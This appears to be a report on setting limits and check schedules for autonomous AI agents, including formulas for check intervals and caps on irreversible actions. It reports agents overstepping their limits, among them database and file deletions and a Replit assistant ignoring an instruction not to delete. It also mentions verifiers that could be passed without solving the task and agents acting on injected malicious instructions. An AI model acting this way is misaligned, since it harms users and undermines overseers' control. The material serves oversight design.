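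### Benchmarks and real work

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete tasks from its researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

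If agents complete slightly less than half of these tasks, their 50% horizon on real research work is probably around three hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a 40-hour working week, so the benchmark horizon is roughly 13 times as long. The comparison is rough, partly because the agents at OpenAI may have run on other models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) claims a larger gap. At 80% success, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam got the benchmark horizon by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so it isn't a direct METR measurement.

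A comparison at 80% success also depends heavily on the shape of each curve. Suppose the 50% horizons are 40 hours on the benchmark and 3 hours at work, a ratio of 13. If the hazard is constant on the benchmark and success at work follows a Weibull curve with shape 0.6, the 80% horizons are 12.9 hours and 27 minutes, a ratio of 28. Greater variation in difficulty among real tasks of the same length could therefore explain most of the difference between a 13-fold and a 33-fold gap.

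Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks don't clearly support this for the longer period since March. Success on those tasks rose from 23% to 46%, which implies that the horizon grew 1.9-fold under a constant hazard, 2.9-fold under a Weibull curve of shape 0.6, and 4.2-fold under the logistic curve from the 8-hour example. A doubling every 3.6 months would give 3.8-fold growth over the same seven months, so real work is falling behind the benchmark under the first two curves but not under the third.

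Naam is right that a gap exists. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR had warned of such a gap all along. Its original tasks are self-contained and a program scores them, whereas real work involves other people and unwritten requirements. METR's human times also come from people new to the project. An employee who knows the codebase would be faster, so a task that takes an OpenAI employee two hours may be harder than a two-hour task in METR's suite.

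Because of this gap, an owner can't apply a benchmark horizon to a shop without testing the agent on shop work. The gap doesn't make the benchmark wrong about its own tasks.

### What the curves reveal about causes

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it lost track of its files, decided badly with accurate information, or lacked a skill. Bad decisions were the most common first error in Wang and colleagues' failed runs, so a short horizon is weak evidence of a faulty world model.

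Comparing repeated runs of the same task gives some evidence of why an agent fails. If its picture of the task went wrong by chance, some runs would fail and others would succeed. On a third of the roughly two-hour tasks, GPT-5 failed every time, which suggests that it lacked some ability or made the same mistake in each run. A repeated mistake could still be a wrong belief, for example if the instructions mislead the agent each time.

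Ord took the constant hazard rate as a sign that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, and Hamilton took the lower shape parameter for humans as a sign that people correct errors better. Both inferences require knowing the hazard rate within a task, which the success curve across tasks doesn't show. As Ord noted in 2025, human success rates may decline slowly just because METR's testers differ in ability.

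Compounding errors would make the hazard rise during a task, and there are hints of such a rise in Zhao's analysis of repeated runs. But the same pattern would appear if difficulty grows faster than human time. In Zhao's number chains, lengthening the task reduced accuracy even on steps before the added ones, so errors in the added steps can hardly explain that drop.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks for AI assistants and measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Success was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest within the same family. The paper cautions that this association doesn't prove that length causes failure, since longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

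Better evidence would come from running the same task in a shorter and a longer version and recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. Zhao recommends this to benchmark designers and expects it to require little extra from those who already repeat their runs. If designers also compared the agent's beliefs with the true state at each checkpoint, as Song and Cai do, they could see whether a wrong belief came before the failure.

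## Deciding whether task length should limit autonomy

An owner who has seen how success falls with task length may want a rule such as "no job longer than half a day". The rule could cap the total length of a job, or it could cap the unchecked interval, which would let a job run for weeks as long as something independent of the agent checks the work every half day. Nijkamp and colleagues ran their agent for ten days, with a person checking in once a day. That trial would have met a one-day cap on the unchecked interval without any changes, but a one-day cap on total length would have forbidden it.

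Suppose that on each day of a five-day job, a shop agent has a 10% chance of making a mistake that ruins that day's work and everything after it. If nobody checks until the end, the agent wastes about 1.3 days of work on average. If someone checks every evening and always catches the mistake, the average falls to half a day. Checking limits the damage but doesn't make the agent more reliable, since the chance of at least one mistake is 41% either way. Limiting the task to one day would avoid the later mistakes, but only by leaving most of the job undone.

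### The case for a limit

The best argument for capping total length is that longer jobs fail more often and some jobs have no useful checkpoints. If a stock valuation is useless until it is complete, and nobody can tell whether it is right before then, the owner should only give the agent valuations short enough for it to get right.

Long jobs are also more likely to include something that only a person can do. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used a language model to estimate how far an agent could take over each of 18,796 work tasks. The estimated chance that an agent could do the whole task was highest for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. The model also estimated the task lengths, so 12 minutes is not a measured limit. Longer tasks tend to combine several steps, and an agent can't do the whole task if even one step needs human judgment or sign-off. This suggests having the agent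 stop when it needs sign-off rather than after a set time.

The delay between an error and its discovery tends to grow with the length of the run. Wang and colleagues found a median delay of 18 steps in a system whose typical run had 33 steps, and 5 steps in one whose typical run had 9. This is partly because they count an error as discovered when the agent gives its wrong final answer or the run ends. But that is also when an owner who never checks would find out. An earlier check would shorten the delay without ending the job, so this is a reason to limit how long the agent runs unchecked.

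Long logs are also hard to review. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that people detect errors less reliably when they have to follow long reasoning traces and keep switching context. Wang and colleagues excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters from their study because they thought no person or model could read them in one pass. A long job would be easier to review one day at a time.

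Finally, a length limit is simple because it needs only a clock or a counter, and an auditor can confirm from the log that the agent obeyed it. A rule based on risk requires someone to decide which actions are risky, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) note in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. A length limit also works when nobody is watching the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving agents a limited lifespan so that they shut down by themselves if the program controlling them has stopped.

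### The case against

Length is a poor proxy for harm, because most of an agent's actions are harmless and a few are not. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. That is one in 125. A cap of 100 actions counts a payment and a file search as the same. (The share depends on the work. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and an agent that emails customers all day would have a far higher share.)

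A cap on total length also cuts off the end of a run, but faults often enter near the beginning. Stopping a 100-step run at step 50 would leave most of the early faults in place.

Interruptions can waste computing time. In Nijkamp and colleagues' trial, some of the agent's sessions monitored a training job on another computer. If a session ended before the job did, that computer could sit idle until the main agent next woke up. After this happened twice, the software blocked such sessions from ending early. A strict time limit on sessions would have brought the problem back.

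Frequent checks also tire the people who make them. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), people review less well when approval requests are too frequent or come under time pressure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that someone who approves every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. At Anthropic's rate, that person would approve about 124 reversible actions for every irreversible one. This is a reason to avoid very short unchecked intervals, but only if a person does the checking, because a program that compares invoices with deliveries doesn't get tired.

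A fixed limit of either kind also goes out of date. If the growth that METR measured continues, a limit that matches the best agent's horizon today will be about a tenth of the best agent's horizon in a year. This is a reason to review the limit regularly, but not to raise it automatically, since performance on real work may improve more slowly than the measured horizon.

### Stakes, reversibility, verifiability and familiarity

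Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it, and duration is only one of them. Others include how much a failure would cost, whether anyone can undo the effects, how easily someone can verify the result, and how uncertain the environment is. A few jobs in a shop show how far these can diverge from length:

| Job | Human time | Cost of a mistake | Reversible? | Easy to verify? | Familiar? |
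|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft new descriptions for every product | A week | Low | Yes | Yes, from a sample | Yes |
| Match last year's invoices to payments | Two days | Medium | Yes | Yes, the totals must agree | Yes |
| Reorder coffee from the usual supplier | Five minutes | Low | Until it ships | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a deposit to a new supplier | Five minutes | High | No | Not until delivery | No |

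A half-day limit would forbid the first two jobs and allow the last, which is the only one that could do serious harm.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, turns similar characteristics into a decision table. The table bases the level of autonomy on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the system has done on that type of task, but not on the task's length. For well-defined, easily verified work on which the system has a long record, it allows the highest level of autonomy if errors would be minor, but a level two steps lower if they would be serious. A system starts as unproven on every new type of task, however capable it is in general. If a coffee shop began to sell furniture, an agent with a perfect record of ordering coffee would therefore be unproven at ordering furniture.

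*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes much the same view. It argues that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends choosing the points for human decisions according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It says these requirements can relax once an agent has proved reliable. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to software, with quick reviews for routine updates and closer ones for changes to logins, encryption and infrastructure. It adds that researchers still need to find out whether developers would work around such rules.

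These criteria have their own weaknesses. The stakes may become clear only after something has gone wrong. An action may stop being reversible, as when an order ships, and an agent can undo a price change but not the sales it made at the wrong price. A result may pass a check that tests the wrong thing. A good record is weaker evidence about the agent once its tools or environment have changed, which is why Feng and colleagues would require a new assessment after either change. An owner who can't judge any of this for a new job has a good reason to start with a short one.

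Length also affects how to supervise a task. Tomašev and colleagues argue that short, low-stakes, predictable tasks can skip most formalities because supervising them would take more effort than the tasks are worth. Long tasks need plans that someone can change along the way.

### How much control to give up

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument against giving agents too much autonomy, defines five levels of agent by how much the model controls, not by how long it runs. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which of the developers' functions to run, when to run them and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set in advance, and only this level counts as fully autonomous. An agent that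 runs for a month could therefore be less autonomous than one that runs for ten seconds.

Mitchell and colleagues considered how rising autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control. Their review covered products and earlier research but did not count harms, so an owner can't use it to estimate how much risk each level of autonomy adds. Coding agents now routinely write and run their own code, so whether they are fully autonomous depends on what counts as a limit set in advance. An agent confined to a test environment has such a limit, even if it can run any code there.

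Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from the agent's capability. Their five levels depend on what the user does:

1. As an operator, the user makes the plans and calls on the agent for help.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user responds only to obstacles and consequential actions.
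5. As an observer, the user can watch and can switch the agent off, but can't redirect it.

A very capable agent can work at a low level of autonomy if it has to ask before every action, and a weaker one can work alone on a simple task. Feng and colleagues worry that users who approve an agent's actions will stop paying attention, and that an agent whose user only observes will compound its errors. Still, they think the highest level of autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, or where human intervention would make the result worse.

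They also propose a way to measure how much help an agent needs. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user, then lets the user do a little more in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. This would be more useful to an owner than a time horizon alone, because it shows what kind of supervision makes the agent good enough.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both hold that a person should be able to stop the agent, and neither proposes a limit on how long it runs. They differ mainly on whether an off-switch alone can ever provide enough control.

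### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic's study suggests that people could safely give agents more autonomy than they do. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

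Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had run 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues that a rule requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

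The study is good evidence of what users do, but not of whether they catch the errors that matter. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and software is easier to test than most work. Anthropic also sells the agents, so it benefits if people give them more autonomy. In its data from customers' agents, humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where an unnoticed mistake may be more likely.

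Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a reason for more caution. They tested 15 models released over 24 months, repeating each task five times, rewording the instructions and making tools fail on purpose. Accuracy improved much more than reliability did. One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

$$(2p-1)^2,$$

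where $p$ is the share of repeated runs in which the agent solved that task. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both are 50% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second 0. An owner can give the first agent only the jobs it is good at. With the second, every job needs a check.

Consistency stayed low even in recent models. They got better at stating how confident they were overall, but on the GAIA questions they didn't get noticeably better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. An agent that can't tell when it is wrong can't be relied on to ask for a check at the right moment. Recent models broke rules much less often, however. The tests cover only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and no models released since mid-2026.

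Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because most Claude Code users are present and can step in. Neither study shows that a longer job is unsafe if someone competent keeps checking it.

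### Four test cases

Length and reversibility can combine in different ways, and the two kinds of limit don't help equally in each:

| Case | Cap on total length | Shorter unchecked interval |
|---|---|---|
| Long and reversible | Saves money at most | Saves wasted work |
| Long and irreversible | Reduces the number of dangerous actions | Stops repeated mistakes, but may miss the first |
| Short and irreversible | No help | Helps only if the check comes before the action |
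| Long with automatic verification | Little help | Already short, if the verifier is sound |

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a long, reversible job in which an agent chose its own tasks and worked unsupervised through the night after its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. It could inspect the computer, write reports, build tools and do maintenance that the user could undo, but it couldn't publish anything, spend money or make destructive changes. The worst likely outcome was a wasted night, so a two-hour cap would have protected the user from very little and prevented most of the useful work.

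Suppose the shop agent spends a month paying suppliers. If it takes 1,000 actions and 0.8% are irreversible payments, it makes about eight such payments. If each has a 2% chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of at least one bad payment is about 15%. Halving the length of the job would roughly halve that chance, but also halve the work done. Approving the eight payments in advance would take a few minutes and could prevent nearly all the harm. A daily check would find a bad payment only after the money had gone, though it could stop the agent from repeating the mistake the next day.

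Short, irreversible failures are the clearest evidence against relying on task length to limit autonomy. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code erased 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. Any time limit short enough to prevent the nine-second deletion would also cut off most ordinary work, since half of Claude Code's turns last longer than 45 seconds.

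How much an agent can destroy depends mainly on what it can access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season and months of work. Restricting access would have prevented this, and a separate backup would have made the deletion reversible. Instructions alone are not enough, since Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it.

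If an action can't be undone, the check has to come before it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an agent that asks only after such an action notifies the user but gives them no control. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the false alarm by comparing separate warning systems before anyone retaliated.

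Automatic verification makes a long job much safer, because a program can check each result as it arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting a task until every piece has a result that someone or something can verify. For part of their trial, Nijkamp and colleagues had a clear measurement in the time each training step took. Three sessions without guidance ended at 958 seconds per step. The main agent then listed six possible causes and gave a worker new instructions every 30 minutes, and the time fell to 180 seconds within one session. The list of causes may have helped as much as the frequent guidance.

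But a verifier can be wrong. Before one experiment in the same trial, an independent reviewer found a way to pass the automatic check without solving the task, and the agent rebuilt the task set. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of apparent successes on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, came from weak tests or leaked training data. They also found that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. A long run gives an agent more chances to come across a flaw in the verifier, so a person should spend their time checking the verifier rather than every result.

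### When to cap total length

A cap on total length makes sense for jobs that nobody can usefully check before the end, for new kinds of work where the owner can't yet judge the risks, and for agents that might keep running after everyone has forgotten them. It can also limit costs, although a spending limit does this more directly. Otherwise, the owner should let the job run and limit what the agent can do before the next check.

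*Minimal Oversight* (2026) defines that limit, the time a system can run without human intervention, as how far its performance can fall before it becomes unacceptable, divided by how fast it falls. The five-day limit on the coffee forecast follows the same rule and stays the same whether the agent runs the shop for a week or a year. An irreversible payment leaves no room for a fall in performance, so it needs approval no matter how recently someone checked the stock.

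## Calculating how long an agent may run between checks

To set the unchecked interval, the shop owner needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, how many of them a check catches, and what a check costs. Suppose the agent will reorder stock, match invoices and update prices. The owner first gives it 40 trial jobs and compares every result with the shelves and the accounts. The figures here are invented, but an owner could get most of them from such a trial:

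| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| First failures in the trial | 13 in 150 hours of work | Measured |
| Hazard rate, $h$ | 0.087 per hour | Calculated, assuming a constant rate |
| Cost of a check, $c$ | 0.1 hour | Time measured, value relative to the agent's work assumed |
| Share of errors that a check detects, $d$ | 0.5 | Measured: a reviewer found 10 of 20 planted errors |
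| Damage from an error | All work from the error until a check finds it | Assumed |
| Chance that a payment rests on a false belief, $q$ | 0.5% | Assumed |

Hours here mean the time a person would need for the work. If the failure rate is constant, we can estimate it by dividing the number of first failures by the total hours of work, counting each job up to its first failure, or to its end if it had none. With 13 first failures in 150 hours, the estimated rate is 0.087 per hour, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of 8 hours.

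### Balancing checks against lost work

Checking every $T$ hours costs $c/T$ per hour of work. An error is equally likely to occur at any point between two checks, so on average it spoils $T/2$ hours of work before the next one. Every check that misses it lets it spoil another $T$ hours. If each check detects the error with probability $d$, an average of $1/d - 1$ checks miss it, and the average error spoils

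$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{d} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

hours of work. The total cost per hour of work is therefore

$$\frac{c}{T} + hT\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{c}{h\,(1/d - 1/2)}}.$$

If checks caught every error, the owner should check every 1.5 hours. With $d = 0.5$, the interval falls to 0.88 hours, or 53 minutes, and checks and spoiled work together take up about 23% of the agent's working time. Halving or doubling the interval increases this lost time by only a quarter, so the interval doesn't have to be exact.

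Setting $c$ to 0.1 hour assumes that the reviewer's time is worth as much as the agent's. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs ten times as much as redoing an hour of the agent's work, a six-minute check has $c = 1$ and the interval rises to 2.8 hours. $c$ includes only the time a check takes regardless of how much work there is to review, such as opening the accounts and walking to the storeroom. Reading 100 invoices takes about as long in one sitting as in five, so the reading time doesn't affect the interval.

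### Young's formula

Computer engineers worked out a similar formula in the 1970s for long calculations on machines that sometimes crash. Saving a copy of the calculation, called a checkpoint, takes time, but a crash destroys everything since the last copy. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a simplified derivation of the answer that Young published in 1974:

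$$T^* = \sqrt{2 \times \text{time to save a copy} \times \text{average time between failures}}.$$

The average time between failures is $1/h$, so this is the shop's formula with $d = 1$. The formulas agree, even though a crash destroys the work done before it and a false belief spoils the work done after it, because each wastes half an interval of work on average.

The shop loses that little only if the reviewer can find where the error began and keep the earlier work. Computers often can't do this with silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2017) explains that the machine then has to redo everything since the last verified copy. If the shop had to do the same, the factor of 2 would disappear from the formula, and its interval with perfect checks would fall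 from 91 minutes to 64.

Cavelan and colleagues also calculate when adding quick, unreliable checks between thorough ones saves time. Suppose a program can reconcile the shop's invoices in 18 seconds and catches half of all errors. By their formula, spacing four such checks evenly between two perfect reviews would let the owner extend the time between reviews from 64 minutes to 83 and cut the total time spent on checking and redoing work by about 7%. The gain is modest because an error found early still means redoing the work since the last review.

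### Published methods for spacing checks

The closest test of such a formula on a current agent comes from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. They had GPT-6 Astra do chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers, in which each result feeds into the next. The model made a mistake in 4.9% of steps, and without checks it got only 51 of 100 chains right. If a failed check means redoing every step since the last one, the best number of steps between checks is

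$$k^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{4c}{\beta}} - c\right), \qquad \beta = -\ln(1 - e),$$

where $e$ is the error rate per step and $c$ the cost of a check, measured in steps. They priced a check at 0.874 of a step, which gives 3.8. They committed to a check every 4 steps before running 100 new chains, and 99 of those came out right. The cost was 25.2 steps per chain, as predicted, compared with 16 for an unchecked run. However, the checker was a program that never missed an error, and few shops have one.

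Checks can be spaced unevenly. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) schedule them with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds, for each earlier step, the next check that minimizes total time. That total includes the user's time to confirm a result, search for the first wrong step and explain the correction, plus the agent's time to redo the work from there. Each step can have its own error rate, so steps that are more likely to go wrong get more checks. In a study with 48 people supervising simulated agents, this schedule cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The study didn't compare it with evenly spaced checks.

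The schedule also assumes that users recognise an error when they see one. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, which used real agents, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those trials, they had noticed that the result looked wrong but expected the agent to correct itself.

Another approach is to check when something looks wrong. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compares checks every $k$ steps with checks triggered by events that a trained model recognises. The fixed schedule cost considerably more on both benchmarks. It was less accurate on the shorter website tasks but competitive on the longer desktop tasks. Checking more often achieves little when the checker is weak. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), having an ordinary AI verifier check every five steps instead of only at the end raised success on desktop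 tasks from 23.4% to 24.3%.

An owner can also use the formula to test an existing schedule. In the ten-day trial by Nijkamp and colleagues, independent reviews came every 6.4 hours of operation on average. Assuming the reviews' seven critical findings were separate errors and the reviews missed none, that schedule would be the cheapest if a review cost as much as 45 minutes of the agent's work. This estimate is rough because the reviews came before important steps rather than at fixed times, and some probably prevented errors.

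### A cap on irreversible actions

A loss that doesn't grow with time has no effect on the interval $T^*$, however large the loss is. For example, a deposit paid to a fraudster costs the same whether the owner finds out in an hour or a day, so it only adds a constant to the total cost. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, found the same for the fixed time a computer needs to recover from an error. Irreversible actions therefore need a separate limit.

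The simplest limit is a count. If each payment has a chance $q$ of resting on a false belief, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ payments does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.5\%$, ten payments carry a total risk of 4.9% and eleven carry 5.4%. An owner who accepts a risk of up to 5% would let the agent make ten payments and then require a person to review them before it makes more.

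The assumed 0.5% risk per payment is optimistic for this agent. With a check every 53 minutes that finds half the errors, the agent spends about 11% of its working time with an undiscovered error. The assumed risk is plausible only if about one error in 23 affects payments, or if the agent confirms the details with the supplier each time.

The 5% limit holds even if the payments aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong can't exceed ten times 0.5%. Dependence does affect how many go wrong together. A single wrong account number in the agent's notes could misdirect all ten, so the owner should also cap the total amount.

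Several published methods replace the count with a weighted total. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military agents, scores every action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and requires a person to reauthorise the agent when the sum of the scores reaches a limit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives agents that manage computer networks separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a harmful change. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses ideas from insurance to put a cautious price on each action, and the action goes ahead only if that price fits within the remaining reserve. Otherwise the system chooses a safer action or asks for help.

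*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulation to show why limits on single actions aren't enough. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a trading day. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order stayed within the $50,000 limit, but total exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times that amount.

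Mohammadi's remedy is a shared budget. Before each order goes out, software outside the agents estimates the company's loss after any refund, using the 95th percentile. It deducts that amount from the budget, or refuses the order if too little is left. This kept exposure within the limit in all 300 runs. It allowed all the routine orders before the alert, but only 14% of the orders after it.

The budget works only if the prices are correct. When Mohammadi charged half the correct price, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. When the alert also reduced the share of money the company could recover, from 75% to 25%, 59% of runs exceeded it. Charging too much is safer, but at four times the correct price, the agents completed only 5% of the proposed purchases by value.

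The owner could also have the agent verify what it remembers before it pays. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that a check is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the supplier's account number has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would reveal half of such mistakes, and delaying the payment costs $20. A clean check lowers the chance of a mistake to about 1%. For payments above roughly $2,000, the expected loss from paying is still more than $20, so the agent shouldn't pay even after a clean check, and the owner needs a better check or a phone call.

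### How much evidence a reliability claim needs

Some owners will care more about reliability than about the cost of lost work. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) describes a rule for machines that suits them: inspect often enough that the chance of a failure before the next inspection stays below a limit $Q$. Under a constant hazard the longest permitted interval is

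$$T = \frac{-\ln(1 - Q)}{h}.$$

With a 5% limit, the shop agent can run for 36 minutes between checks, but with a 1% limit it can run for only 7 minutes, hardly longer than the check itself takes. Finding a more reliable agent then makes more sense than checking this one more often.

Showing that another agent is at least 99% reliable, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 clean runs, as noted earlier. This is because an agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has only a 4.95% chance of passing 299 runs in a row, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the approximation that after $n$ runs without failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion clean runs.

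A few failures raise the number considerably. The table's first column of results comes from *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies simulated robots, and the other applies the same statistical method to a stricter target:

| Failures seen | Runs needed for 95% reliability at 90% confidence | Runs needed for 99% reliability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
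| 3 | 132 | 773 |

The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who checks the results after every run and stops when they are good enough needs wider error margins and therefore more runs. The runs also have to resemble the real work, since processing the same invoice correctly 299 times proves little about other invoices.

Small tests often can't show whether an agent meets a standard. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), the lower end of the confidence interval was 78.9% after 50 trials, too low to confirm that the agent met a standard of 85%. Fixed rules in software can reduce the amount of testing. The reasoning in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* implies that if these rules guarantee the right result in 90% of cases, the owner needs only about a tenth as many runs, all on the remaining cases.

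### What changes the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the 53-minute interval:

| Input changed | Interval in minutes |
|---|---|
| Hazard halves, or doubles | 74, or 37 |
| Check costs twelve minutes, or three | 74, or 37 |
| Check detects 90% of errors, or 20% | 82, or 30 |
| An error means redoing everything since the last clean check | 46 |
| 50% horizon of 40 hours, or 3 hours | 118, or 32 |
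| Falling hazard (Weibull shape 0.6), half an hour into a job, or 8 hours in | 39, or 68 |
| Rising hazard (shape 2), half an hour into a job, or 8 hours in | 149, or 37 |

Because the interval depends on the square root of the hazard, an error in the estimated hazard changes the interval by a smaller proportion. With only 13 failures in the trial, the true hazard could be from 0.046 to 0.148 an hour (a 95% range), but the interval changes only from 72 to 40 minutes. A small trial is therefore good enough for setting an interval, though far too small for claiming 99% reliability.

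Taking the hazard from the wrong source is a bigger mistake. The rough horizons given earlier were 40 hours for a benchmark and 3 hours for real research work. An owner who used the benchmark figure for real research work would check every two hours instead of every half hour, and checks and lost work together would take up about twice as much time as they should.

How the hazard changes during a run matters about as much, and success rates alone don't show it. The studies of failed runs found that serious faults usually enter early, so an owner who expects the hazard to rise and leaves the agent alone for the first two hours could miss them. Until the owner has data from checkpoints within their own jobs, checking at equal intervals, plus once early in the run, is a reasonable compromise.

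Doubling $q$ from 0.5% to 1% halves the cap on payments from ten to five, because the formula for the cap has no square root to reduce the effect. The owner would need 598 correct payments in a row to show at 95% confidence that $q$ is no higher than 0.5%, so $q$ is the least certain number in the calculation and calls for the most caution.

### Where the calculation breaks

The formula assumes that each check is equally likely to catch an error, even if earlier checks missed it, but a check that misses a mistake once will often miss it again. Suppose the reviewer always notices wrong quantities and never notices wrong suppliers, and that the two are equally common. The average detection rate is still 0.5, so the formula still gives an interval of 53 minutes. But the reviewer will miss the wrong suppliers however often they check, and the best interval for wrong quantities alone is 2.1 hours.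 The owner should check less than half as often and use the saved time for a different check, such as comparing each supplier with a list. The owner can detect this problem by recording which kinds of planted errors the reviewer misses.

Some errors, such as an order that never went through, become obvious only later. Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) study this case for computers in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*. A saved copy that passed its check may still contain an error too recent to detect, so they keep at least two copies and go back to the oldest when a check fails. Aupy and colleagues add that when there is room for only a few copies, saving too often can be harmful, because the last clean copy may be overwritten before anyone discovers the error. If a shop saves the agent's notes every hour and keeps five copies, it will have no clean copy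 left when it discovers on Thursday that Monday's order failed.

Correlated errors within one run are less of a problem than they may seem, because the formula already counts all work after an undetected error as lost, so further mistakes add nothing to the loss. Zhao and colleagues found in their arithmetic tests that error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, but they also proved that the expected cost stays within known bounds if the hazard does.

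Errors shared between agents are more dangerous. Mohammadi examined public test runs in which many agents received the same malicious instruction while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of them then took the same kind of external action. Ten shop agents that read the same false price list don't pose ten independent risks, and an auditor who reads that list may make the same mistake.

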